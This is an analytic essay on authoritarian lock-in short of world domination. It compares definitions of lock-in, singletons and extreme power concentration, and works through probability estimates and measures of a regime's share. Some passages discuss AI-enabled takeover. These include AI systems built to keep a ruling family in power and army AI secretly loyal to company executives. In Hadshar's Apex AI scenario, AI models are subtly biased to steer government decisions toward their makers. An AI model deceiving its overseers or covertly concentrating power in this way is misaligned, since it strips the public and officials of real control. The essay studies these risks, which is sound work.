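# Authoritarian lock-in short of world domination: how to define it and assess the risk

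## Why the size of a regime's control matters

Authoritarian lock-in would occur if a government whose people cannot remove or effectively check their rulers became so durable that it determined part of the long-term future. Its most familiar form is world domination, or global lock-in, in which one regime or small group controls the whole world and no rival can resist it. In partial lock-in, a regime could indefinitely hold a large country, a bloc of countries or a portion of the resources in space while other powers continue to exist. The regime's share is the fraction it holds of a stated total, such as people, economic output, usable resources or value.

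Estimates of the risk can differ enormously depending on how much a regime must control to count. In a 2024 version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. David Althaus, who has written on long-term risks from malevolent leaders, replied that he too thought it very unlikely that such a regime would control all or even most of humanity's future. But he put the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a non-trivial fraction of the universe, and cause astronomical suffering there indefinitely, at perhaps more than 1%, though he said he had not thought about the number much.

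One per cent is 300 times 1 in 30,000, but both estimates can be right because they are probabilities of different events. A regime that controls everything also controls a non-trivial fraction of everything, so the chance of a regime controlling at least that fraction is at least as high as the chance of one controlling everything, and may be far higher. The events also differ in ways other than the share controlled. Althaus counted fanatical regimes that might not be totalitarian, which makes his event more likely, and required suffering on a vast scale, which makes it less likely. The factor of 300 therefore does not measure how much the share alone matters.

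Some of the gap is ordinary disagreement about politics. Clare expects most other countries to work against a rising totalitarian superpower, since its success would be bad for all of them. Althaus doubted this, pointing out that Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan cooperated, and that Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea seem to have formed a loose alliance today. Clare's expectation is also more plausible for a regime that threatens everybody than for one that stays within its own borders.

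80,000 Hours now puts the risk at 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, over roughly the next century, which is some ninety times the figure Althaus was responding to. In August 2024, Clare's 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* had called the chance "much less than 1%", which is consistent with both figures. 80,000 Hours has also widened its definition. Its earlier profile, under the same title as the current one, defined stable totalitarianism as a global regime lasting an extremely long time. The current profile requires a regime to dominate "all, or at least a substantial part" of the world, and in one of its scenarios the rulers of a single large country entrench themselves with technology that they may have bought, copied or stolen.

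The current calculation still includes a step in which the rulers gain a decisive advantage over their rivals, but a regime would not need that advantage just to keep control of its own country. Yet Clare writes that entrenchment inside one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. If he is right, the 0.3% estimate may leave out the largest part of the risk.

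### Authoritarian rule, totalitarian rule and lock-in

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and his co-authors, follows the political scientist Juan Linz in placing political systems on a spectrum from open to closed. Liberal democracies, at the open end, have competitive elections, civil liberties and institutional checks on power. Authoritarian regimes concentrate power in one leader or party but tolerate some private autonomy. Totalitarian regimes, such as Stalin's Soviet Union and wartime Nazi Germany, add complete ideological control and mass mobilisation, and leave almost no private life. Totalitarianism is therefore an extreme form of authoritarianism that most authoritarian regimes never reach.

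An estimate of the risk of authoritarian lock-in covers many more regimes than an estimate of totalitarian lock-in. About half the world's countries are autocratic according to the classification 80,000 Hours takes from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, and only a handful of those are totalitarian. But Althaus and his co-authors attribute about 60% of all deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies, though they stress that many of their classifications are uncertain. They also argue that an authoritarian regime can become totalitarian comparatively easily, because the machinery of central control already exists. A regime could therefore make its hold on power permanent while it was fairly mild and become much harsher afterwards.

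"Lock-in" has competing definitions. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it in terms of predictability. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if it was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still treats things like the weather as chance. Someone with ordinary knowledge can be unsure what that observer would predict. In this sense, calling a regime "50% likely to be very stable" means giving even odds that the observer would expect it to last a very long time.

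In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had instead described lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this wording depends on who could make the change and which options they have. For example, a ruling family might hand its army and police to AI systems built to keep the family in power. The systems are physically able to stand down but never will, so whether change is "almost impossible" depends on whether their unused ability counts. Under the predictive definition, the family's rule is locked in if a well-informed observer would expect it to last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

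The predictive definition doesn't require a single ruler. It also covers a future in which independent groups colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The paper's main concern is global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much narrower range than before. Partial authoritarian lock-in can happen without it, since the government of a fifth of humanity could become permanent while the values of all the other powers could still change. The definition includes lock-in that ends after millions of years, for instance on contact with an alien civilisation, provided that it substantially affects how valuable the future is. Lock-in may also arrive gradually, as a regime that expects to survive a few decades uses that time to secure a few centuries.

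### Why permanence carries so much weight

According to Clare, the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps more than 100 million. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. But most of these regimes ended within decades. Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years. The survivors and their children went on to live under other governments. A permanent regime would remove that prospect for everyone under it, including people born long after the takeover.

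A longer-lasting regime also affects more lives. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions. Suppose the world's population stays at 8 billion. A regime that ruled everyone for a century would account for 800 billion person-years of subjection. A regime that ruled 1% of people for a million years would account for 80 trillion, a hundred times as many. For people who give future lives the same weight as present ones, a small permanent tyranny can therefore matter more than a large temporary one. Someone who discounts the distant future heavily will instead care mainly about the first few generations.

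The comparison also assumes that a regime could last so long, and none has come close. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make such durability technically feasible. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most causes of change. They are less confident about a trillion years, putting the probability that this is feasible at 20% or more. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build an institution that would last so long. Their argument for survival over millions of years also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers has agreed to set up the institution, so it does not directly apply to a regime with strong rivals.

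How much of the world a regime controls matters because some of the forces that end regimes come from inside the country and others come from abroad. Rose Hadshar (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, gives three reasons why AI could make concentrated power hard to reverse. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. And a single global ruler would have no foreign enemies. A regime confined to one country could benefit from automation and AI successors as much as a world government could, but other states could still threaten it.

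An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been. An unending totalitarian world government would clearly qualify, and Clare describes being trapped under such rule as a fate as bad as extinction, or worse. A regime that permanently controlled a tenth of the world is harder to classify, because most of humanity's potential might survive elsewhere and the definition doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as drastic.

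An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which depends on the absolute amount of suffering, however well the rest of the universe fares. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause suffering on that scale. Someone who mainly wants the future to go as well as possible might tolerate a 1% loss, while someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering could regard the same outcome as among the worst available. Althaus likewise said in his reply to Clare that his worry was much more important from a perspective focused on s-risks than from one focused on the upside.

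### Share, duration and effect

An assessment of authoritarian lock-in has to cover how much a regime controls, for how long, and with what effect.

A regime's share of the world depends on whether one measures population, economic output or something else. Althaus and his co-authors consider three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states have about 2% of the world's population but 0.5% of its economic output. Neither percentage measures the fraction of the resources in space that such states might one day claim.

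Definitions differ just as widely on how long a regime must last. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work Clare cites, estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. A regime that fell after two thousand years would have lasted long enough to fit Caplan's description, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have millions of years in mind.

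Control alone does not determine how people live. Althaus allowed that lasting autocracies might cause fairly little suffering, although he thought enormous suffering was a real possibility. Death tolls are a poor measure of suffering. Althaus and his co-authors write that North Korea has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, while most of its 26 million people live in misery.

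| Estimate | How much | For how long | With what effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2024 figure | The world | Indefinitely | Totalitarian rule | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, current figure | Enough for a decisive advantage over rivals | Indefinitely, starting within roughly a century | Totalitarian rule | 0.3% |
| Caplan | The world | At least 1,000 years, starting within 1,000 years | Totalitarian rule | 5% |
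| Althaus | A non-trivial fraction of the universe | Indefinitely | Astronomical suffering | Perhaps more than 1% |

The three quantities also affect one another. A regime with a larger share has fewer rivals able to bring it down, so it tends to last longer. Security may also change how rulers behave. Hadshar notes that leaders certain of keeping power would no longer need to torture dissidents or censor speech to protect themselves, though they could still do so out of spite or fanatical belief.

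## What counts as indefinite global control

Writers on global lock-in define indefinite global control in several ways, and a future can meet one definition but not another. Some definitions describe a tyranny, while others describe any world with a single power at the top, which might be a democracy. They also differ on whether the rulers must govern everyone directly and on how long "indefinitely" is.

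### The main definitions

Caplan defines the outcome as a "world totalitarian government" that lasts "for a thousand years or more", in a passage from his book chapter *The totalitarian threat* that he quoted on the economics site Econlib (2008). He argues in the chapter that the brutal governments of twentieth-century Russia, Germany and China needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He says they used it mainly to remake human behaviour and turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. A world dictator who wanted only taxes and obedience would therefore probably not meet this definition.

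In *The Precipice*, Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world that keeps its civilisation but in "a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he divides such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest. A totalitarian world state is the usual example, though enforced dystopias need not be totalitarian.

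A system that nobody wants may have no ruler. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anybody who breaks the rules. All the citizens hate the system but obey it because they fear one another. Their society could be as lasting and as miserable as a dictatorship, but it would not be authoritarian lock-in, because no regime controls it.

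Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that its followers enforce so well that everyone adopts it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, which in his view could be good, bad or neutral.

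Bostrom's other term, decisive strategic advantage, refers to a lead, in technology or otherwise, that is large enough to allow complete world domination. It describes one competitor's position, while a singleton is a condition of the whole world. A competitor with such a lead could create a singleton by using its technology to stop anyone else from catching up. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the lead required depends on the circumstances, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. For example, the United States and Russia can devastate each other with nuclear weapons but cannot rule each other.

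*AGI and Lock-in* sets three conditions for a dominant institution: it has uncontested military and economic dominance, it can produce any number of AI agents reliably loyal to its goals, and it tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let the population change the system by voting. A dominant institution, like a singleton, is therefore not necessarily authoritarian.

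In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar is concerned with a world where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. She counts only power held by humans and leaves AI systems that take power for themselves to other profiles. A superintelligent machine that ruled the world for itself would therefore be a singleton but not an example of what she describes.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, 2026) gives the most recent definition, which has three parts. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs mean a majority of the world's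 people, since they describe the extreme risk as one of global disempowerment.

### What a dominant institution has to control

People naturally picture global control as a government that watches everyone and runs everything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider such a government mainly to show that permanent control is feasible at all. An institution with enough loyal AI systems could assign one to watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's annual output, which 80,000 Hours puts at $110 trillion. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6% of today's output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade,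 so a hundredfold fall could take less than ten years or more than twenty-five.

But they doubt that a dominant institution would need to control nearly that much. Their tentative minimum is control over military capabilities, the means of escaping the institution's reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas.

The institution would have to control military capabilities because the clearest way to threaten it is to build enough power to end its dominance. A rival could try to become too strong to attack, but an institution with a very large military lead could probably detect this without much surveillance. A rival could also try to destroy the institution, which would require worldwide destruction if the institution kept copies of everything important in many places. Preventing this might require extensive surveillance, though any civilisation, locked in or not, would face the same problem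 if it wanted to avoid imminent ruin. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that would do only local damage in a decentralised one.

People who escaped to uninhabited parts of space could build their own civilisation and one day return as a threat. The institution would therefore need to prevent unauthorised departures, at least until it had sent out its own settlers and taken all the resources within reach, leaving nowhere to escape to.

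An institution may not need to control ideas to keep indefinite global control. Authoritarian governments censor partly because they depend on human soldiers and officials, whose loyalty can weaken. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, what the rest of the population believed would hardly matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for two exceptions. Some AI systems might remain loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, so the institution would have to keep those arguments from becoming common. The institution might also rely on a less capable kind of AI because its goals were more stable, and would then have to stop others from developing more capable AI.

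A regime that controlled only weapons and departures from Earth could leave schools, courts, newspapers, wages and religion alone, and most people might rarely notice it. Bostrom describes a similar possibility, a superintelligent singleton that would be almost undetectable in daily life because it enforced only a few background conditions, such as general security. So someone could have global control even if there were no world government with offices and tax collectors.

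### Territory, decisions and power without office

The definitions measure different things. Caplan's concerns a world government's rule over territory and the people on it, Hadshar's counts decisions, and Stead and Hobbs's counts people who have lost power. Suppose a totalitarian government ruled all of Earth, but ten thousand people lived in an independent colony on Mars. Caplan's definition, read naturally, would still apply. But the government would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because he excludes any terrestrial world government if there are independent space colonies within reach.

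Hadshar's definition focuses on decisions, so seizing one government, even the world's most powerful, does not meet it. No single institution makes all the important decisions today. A group that seized the United States government in a coup would control the country's armed forces, its laws and much of its economy. But China, the European Union, India and many large companies would still make important decisions, some of them against the group's wishes. Hadshar therefore thinks there might still be a long path from a successful power grab to control over the future as a whole.

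How far a power grab is from global control depends on when it happens. Hadshar thinks that control of the United States or China could be turned into world dominance if the country also led in AI development. If power had already become very concentrated, a coup could be the last step. But the group that seized power might also stop at one country and rule it permanently. That would be partial lock-in, which an estimate based on Hadshar's definition would leave out.

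Some definitions don't require the rulers to hold any office. Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including when others resist. Whether someone can overcome resistance is a useful test because formal authority can be misleading. A monarch who signs every law may be unable to refuse one, and an adviser with no title may always get their way.

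Hadshar uses an invented scenario about a company called Apex AI to show how people could hold power without holding office. By 2032 a council of American officials and AI executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and its systems all run on Apex's technology. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox, the council's economic models predict collapse and China overtaking the United States, and the proposal fails. The models are biased in Apex's favour, too subtly for less advanced systems to detect. By 2035 executives of the two companies could openly take over the council and dictate terms to other nations, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already steer every major decision towards the outcome they want.

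### One ruler or several

Caplan's definition requires a single world government, but his explanation of why totalitarian rule might last does not. On Econlib (2005), he argued that as long as free countries exist, totalitarian states must expose their future leaders to demoralising outside influences or risk falling dangerously behind. According to an older 80,000 Hours profile, he thought this pressure would disappear under a totalitarian world government, but also if every government were totalitarian. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian superstates fight a war that none of them can win. Orwell's world has no world government, singleton or dominant institution, yet it is the best-known picture of permanent tyranny and could be an enforced dystopia in Ord's sense.

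"Small group" is a vaguer threshold than "one government". Neither Hadshar nor Stead and Hobbs says how many people would be too many to count as a small group. A world shared by two allied dictators would probably satisfy both definitions. It would also be a singleton if the alliance were firm enough to act as one agency, but not if either dictator could overthrow the other. A world government that needed a million party members to agree on important decisions would more clearly count as a singleton than as rule by a small group.

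### Having the power and using it

A country can hold a decisive strategic advantage without dominating anyone, because the term covers only what the country could do. The two powers Bostrom attributes to a singleton are also abilities. Stead and Hobbs instead require the actor to use its power in a way that disempowers others. A government that could conquer the world but chose to share its technology and disarm would have had a decisive strategic advantage without ever meeting their definition.

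Counting the ability to take over the world, even if it is never used, draws attention to danger before the holder has done anything irreversible. The outcome is also more probable under this definition, because some people who could take over would decline to. But an unused ability is a poor measure of lock-in in the predictive sense that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favour. Much of the future remains uncertain as long as nobody can foresee what the holder will do. The future becomes locked in only once the decision, or the character of those who will make it, is settled.

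### A thousand years or forever

Caplan is the only one of these writers to specify a number of years, which is a thousand. The older 80,000 Hours profile presents his estimate as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", then gives a much lower estimate, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. Part of this disagreement arises because the two estimates cover different outcomes, since Caplan's thousand-year regime need not be perpetual. The current 80,000 Hours profile is also somewhat inconsistent, describing stable totalitarianism as lasting "many millennia, or even in perpetuity" in one place but including regimes that hold power for "centuries or millennia" in another.

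In passages from *The Precipice* that the older profile reproduces, Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. He sets no minimum length, so the dystopia need not last millions of years, and it need not be impossible to escape. When such a regime ends, humanity is much more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse rather than recover. If the regime leaves humanity's chances intact, Ord calls it a dark age and not a true existential catastrophe.

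Ord's test can give a different answer from a test based on a fixed number of years. A totalitarian world government that lasted 1,200 years, after which people rebuilt free societies and flourished, would meet Caplan's definition but not Ord's. A world tyranny that lasted only 200 years but left a ruined civilisation that then died out would meet Ord's but not Caplan's. Ord's test better fits the reason for worrying about lock-in, but it's much harder to apply because it depends on what would happen after the regime fell.

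The remaining definitions do not settle how long control must last. Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", so it can be permanent but need not be. Hadshar treats durability as a probable consequence of extreme power concentration. Stead and Hobbs include entrenchment in their definition, but describing it as power that nobody can "meaningfully" reverse leaves unclear whose ability to reverse it counts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman found the same problem in Ord's account of lock-in.

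Literal permanence is too strict a requirement. *AGI and Lock-in* names three things that could end even a dominant institution: alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. The best models its authors knew of suggest that humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would prevent travel to all but a few dozen nearby galaxies, and an institution that controlled those galaxies would never meet outsiders again. For comparisons of risk, "indefinitely" is best taken to mean that nothing foreseeable would end the regime.

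### Three cases

The cases in the table illustrate the differences. In the first column, a faction takes over an existing world government and abolishes elections. In the second, a company becomes so powerful that no government can overrule it, although elections continue. In the third, one authoritarian state has overwhelming military superiority and prevents others from building rival forces or settling space, but lets them run their domestic affairs. In every case, a few people are in charge, their position lasts for more than a thousand years, and there are no independent space colonies.

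| Definition | Captured world government | Company above governments | Hands-off hegemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| World totalitarian government | Yes, if it rules by totalitarian methods | No | No |
| Enforced unrecoverable dystopia | Yes, if humanity loses almost all its potential | Depends on what the company does | Possibly, if most of humanity's potential lies in space |
| Singleton | Yes, and perhaps before the takeover too | Yes, if the company can direct governments as well as block them | Yes, if it could also control other states' taxes and borders |
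| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Only if the company could dominate the world | Yes |
| Dominant institution | Yes, if it has enough loyal AI systems | Only if the company has military dominance | Yes, if it has enough loyal AI systems |
| Small group making all important decisions | Yes | Yes, if governments decide nothing important without it | Unclear |
| Entrenched disempowerment of a majority | Yes, if AI made it possible | Yes, if most people lose their power through AI | Probably not |

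A captured world government comes closest to fitting everyone's definition. But "singleton" is a poor label for the harm, because a strong democratic world government would already have been a singleton before the takeover. The case also assumes that the world government has real power. The current 80,000 Hours profile notes that international institutions today enforce their decisions slowly and unevenly. A faction that captured the United Nations would gain little control over anyone.

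A company that can block any law it dislikes is safe from governments, but it might be unable to make them do anything, in which case it would lack the effective control that Bostrom requires. Wealth alone would not make it a dominant institution either, since armies could still seize its data centres. Its position would be much stronger if those armies ran on AI systems secretly loyal to its executives. Stead and Hobbs explicitly include a company that controls AI infrastructure on which governments depend and uses it to dictate terms to them. Whether to call the company an authoritarian regime is partly a question of wording, but if it decides what the law will be and the public can't remove its leaders, it is effectively the government.

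The definitions differ most on the hegemon. It controls weapons and access to space, which is about all it needs to count as a dominant institution. But billions of people might live in countries with free elections and a free press, so there would be no totalitarian world government. It is unclear whether the hegemon meets Hadshar's definition, because it decides the most consequential questions but other states still decide many important ones. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, the result depends on whether people are severely disempowered if they choose their own taxes, schools and courts but can never defend themselves or leave Earth.

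Ord's definition depends on how good those people's lives could otherwise have become. The EA Forum entry notes that, for a classical utilitarian, even a world where everyone permanently lived as well as today's most privileged people might count as a dystopia, because the future could have held far more happiness. By that standard, a mild hegemon that kept humanity on Earth forever could cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about preventing tyranny and suffering would look first at the people inside the hegemon's borders.

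## What counts as control over a substantial share

A regime's share of the future depends on what is being measured, such as population or territory. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols at their peak controlled about 30% of the world's people and 20% of its land, while the British Empire had about 25% of each. The Mongols therefore had a larger share of people but a smaller share of land. A regime's share of the long-term future could vary much more from one measure to another, because most of the future's people do not exist yet and most of its resources are not yet held by anyone.

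The definition also needs to say what the share is a share of. *What is lock-in*, which collects definitions, reports that Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, called lock-in global if it applied to all life originating on Earth. Independent space colonies would therefore rule out global lock-in, as they can rule out a singleton. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) similarly excludes value that would exist whether or not humanity survived, such as the happiness of aliens humans never meet.

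### Five possible totals

The simplest total is the number of people now alive. Governments count their populations, so a country's share is easy to work out, and it shows how many people would be trapped if the country's rulers became impossible to remove now. It is a poor guide to the country's share of later generations, because populations grow and shrink at different rates. It may also become a poor guide to power, because once machines do most of the work and fighting, a country of a billion people may be no more powerful than one of fifty million.

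For anyone concerned with the long term, future people are a better total to measure a regime's share against, but nobody can count them. An estimate has to multiply the resources a regime will hold by the number of people each unit of resources will support and by how long the regime will last. It also depends on who counts as a person. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that the vast majority of beings created after AGI will probably be AI systems whose preferences their makers can choose. If such minds count, a regime could raise its share by running more of them. Some democracies might also count as authoritarian. If a state gave votes to its ten million humans but not to its ten billion conscious AI workers, most of its inhabitants would have no way to remove the government.

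Economic output measures a country's current capacity to buy and build things and to pay soldiers. Statisticians estimate it from national accounts, though poorer countries' shares look larger when the figures are adjusted for lower local prices. Hadshar notes in an 80,000 Hours profile that no country earns more than a quarter of the world total. But output is a yearly flow, and today's ranking may not last. A RAND report on when early leads in AGI become lasting economic dominance describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the leader's advantage erodes.

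Usable resources include land, energy, minerals and eventually star systems. Astronomers can estimate how many stars spacecraft might reach, but any government's share of them can only be forecast, because nobody has built settlements there yet. The share also depends heavily on how large a region is counted. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. If those galaxies were all the same size, a regime with 5% of the Milky Way's star systems would have about one part in 400 billion of the total. A count of star systems also ignores what their owners do with them, since a regime might claim a thousand systems and leave them all empty.

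Value is the total that matters most in discussions of existential catastrophe, and it is the hardest to divide into shares. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as what the world would lose if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures using gambles. On their scale, a superb future is more than twice as good as a mediocre one if a 50–50 gamble between the superb future and extinction is better than the mediocre future for certain. Someone could use either scale to estimate how much worse a given regime would make the future.

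The result would depend on the estimator's ethics and would not be a true share. Value can be negative, so a regime that creates suffering can subtract more value than its resources could have added. Different people can also each get nearly everything they value from the same universe. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that one group turns the Milky Way into a pleasant, ordinary utopia while another fills every other accessible galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups could regard the outcome as close to perfect, although the first would have only one galaxy in 20 billion.

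### One regime, several rankings

As an illustration, suppose an authoritarian regime holds 18% of the world's population, 25% of its economic output and 5% of the star systems within reach. Three large countries and many small ones hold the rest.

| Illustrative shares | People now alive | Economic output | Reachable star systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime | 18% | 25% | 5% |
| Country B | 22% | 10% | 3% |
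| Country C | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| Country D | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| All other countries together | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| The regime's rank | Second | First | Third |

A newspaper could truthfully call the regime the world's largest economy, while someone who cared only about space could call it a minor power.

The regime's share of future minds depends on how densely it populates its territory. Suppose that nearly everyone eventually lives in space and all the other countries support the same number of minds in each star system. If the regime supports ten times as many per system, it will rule about 34% of all minds, second only to Country C. If it supports a tenth as many, it will rule about 0.5%.

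A regime that controls 5% of all systems could have an effect on total value much larger than its share. If the suffering in each of its systems outweighed the good in nineteen flourishing ones, that suffering would cancel out all the good in the other 95%. But if its people lived as well as everyone else, its rule might reduce total value very little, at least on views that give no weight to political freedom for its own sake.

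The regime's share of star systems could depend on how the world divides them up. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider giving an equal portion to everyone alive at the time, while Forethought's essay on path-dependence considers an auction and a rule of finders keepers. With equal portions, the regime's people would receive 18% of the systems, which their government could then seize. In an auction, the regime might win about 25% if it bid in proportion to its output. The 5% in the table could be its share under finders keepers with slow rockets.

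### Where "substantial" begins

One way to define a substantial share is by a number, so that forecasters who disagree are at least estimating the chance of the same event, such as a regime permanently holding at least 10% of the world's people. But the choice of number greatly affects which cases count. About twenty countries have more than 1% of the world's population, only India and China have more than 10%, and none has 50%. Stead and Hobbs in effect use a 50% cut-off, because they require the disempowerment of a majority. Neither the Mongol nor the British Empire would have met it, even if it had lasted forever. North Korea, with about 0.3% of the world's people, would not meet even a 1% cut-off, however completely its rulers controlled them.

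The best reason to reject a fixed number is that nothing special happens when a regime reaches it. With cut-offs at 10% and 50%, a regime that grew from 9.9% to 10.1% of humanity would cross one by adding about 16 million people, while a regime that grew from 11% to 49% would add about three billion without crossing either. Moorhouse and MacAskill class a future as mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, but they concede that there is "nothing magical" about this threshold. On their scale, going from 10% to 20% is worth the same as going from 45% to 55%. Greaves regards both 90% and 50% as reasonable answers to how much value humanity must lose for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. She considers this vagueness desirable because the concept is itself vague.

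A share could instead count as substantial once it enables a regime to do something important, such as blocking international agreements, resisting attack or causing astronomical suffering. This usefully ties the threshold to why the share matters. A regime that governs 3% of the world's people and that nobody can dislodge may matter more in the long run than one that governs 15% but that its neighbours could overrun.

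The share needed depends on the consequence being considered, the technology of the time and the rules then in force. If a treaty needs unanimous consent, one tiny state can block it, but a much larger state might be unable to under majority voting. A very small share may also be enough to resist attack. Forethought's essay points out that even relatively weak powers can keep what they have under defence dominance, when holding territory is much easier and takes fewer resources than seizing it. Causing astronomical suffering might take a smaller share still. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, so a regime that controlled only this galaxy could rule far more people than have ever lived, while holding a negligible share of the affectable universe.

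The remaining option is to set no cut-off and estimate the chance of every possible share. Readers can then apply whatever threshold they like, and nobody has to defend an arbitrary one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that no regime keeps any share permanently, a 6% chance that one keeps 10%, a 3% chance that one keeps 40%, and a 1% chance that one keeps everything. Then the chance of a regime permanently holding at least 1% is 10%, the chance of at least 20% is 4%, and the chance of at least 50% is 1%.

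The main objection to estimating a full distribution is that it takes more judgements than anyone has the evidence to make, such as whether a regime is more likely to keep 37% or 38%. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the chance that it keeps at least 1%, 10% and 50%, for example. This preserves most of the useful information and shows clearly when a conclusion depends on which threshold is used. Consequences can guide the choice of thresholds. Someone worried about astronomical suffering, for instance, might add one far below 1%.

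### A single country

80,000 Hours calls permanent totalitarian rule over a single large country "one country is lost". Clare writes that the world might not lose all the value of its future, but that a substantial fraction of humanity could be condemned to unending oppression. If the country had a sixth of the world's people, they would clearly be a substantial fraction of the generation alive at the time, but their descendants might not be a substantial fraction of later ones. If other countries settled the galaxy and the regime stayed on Earth, its subjects would eventually become a tiny fraction of humanity, even if their number never fell.

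The scenario therefore counts as partial lock-in if we measure the share by people now alive, but it may not if we measure by future people or star systems. Even by the first measure, it counts only if the regime can survive pressure from abroad. MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay that individual countries could use AGI to fix their own institutions in place, but that indefinite lock-in could result if the country became the global hegemon or could "stably retain a share of global power".

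### Coalitions of autocracies

According to Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. They make up about 70% of humanity, so their governments would exceed a 50% cut-off if counted as a single holder, but no one of those governments rules as much as a fifth of the world's people. The same question of whether to count governments together arises with the Cold War. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 33% of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s, but the two largest, the Soviet Union and China, had been bitter rivals since the 1960s.

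Whether to add autocracies' shares together depends on the purpose. The sum is the right figure for how many people live under authoritarian rule, but it should be used to judge whether autocracies could block a treaty or repel an attack only if they would act together. Whether they do so in practice is an empirical question. A sensible definition would count a bloc as a single holder only if it can make decisions its members will carry out even when they would rather not.

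Alliances between dictators rarely meet that requirement, though AI might change this. Forethought's essay describes treaties that AGI could enforce indefinitely. Two countries would build all their military and police AI systems to uphold the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so. Two autocracies bound this way would count as a single holder for whatever the treaty covered, such as mutual defence, even if they remained rivals in everything else.

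A combined share also doesn't show whether the regimes' chances of becoming permanent depend on each other. Suppose ten autocracies each rule 3% of humanity and each has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If those chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one regime becomes permanent, but only about a 1% chance that enough of them do to rule 10% of humanity between them. If either all ten become permanent or none do, both chances are 10%. Full independence is unlikely, because a technology that secured one dictatorship could be sold to the others.

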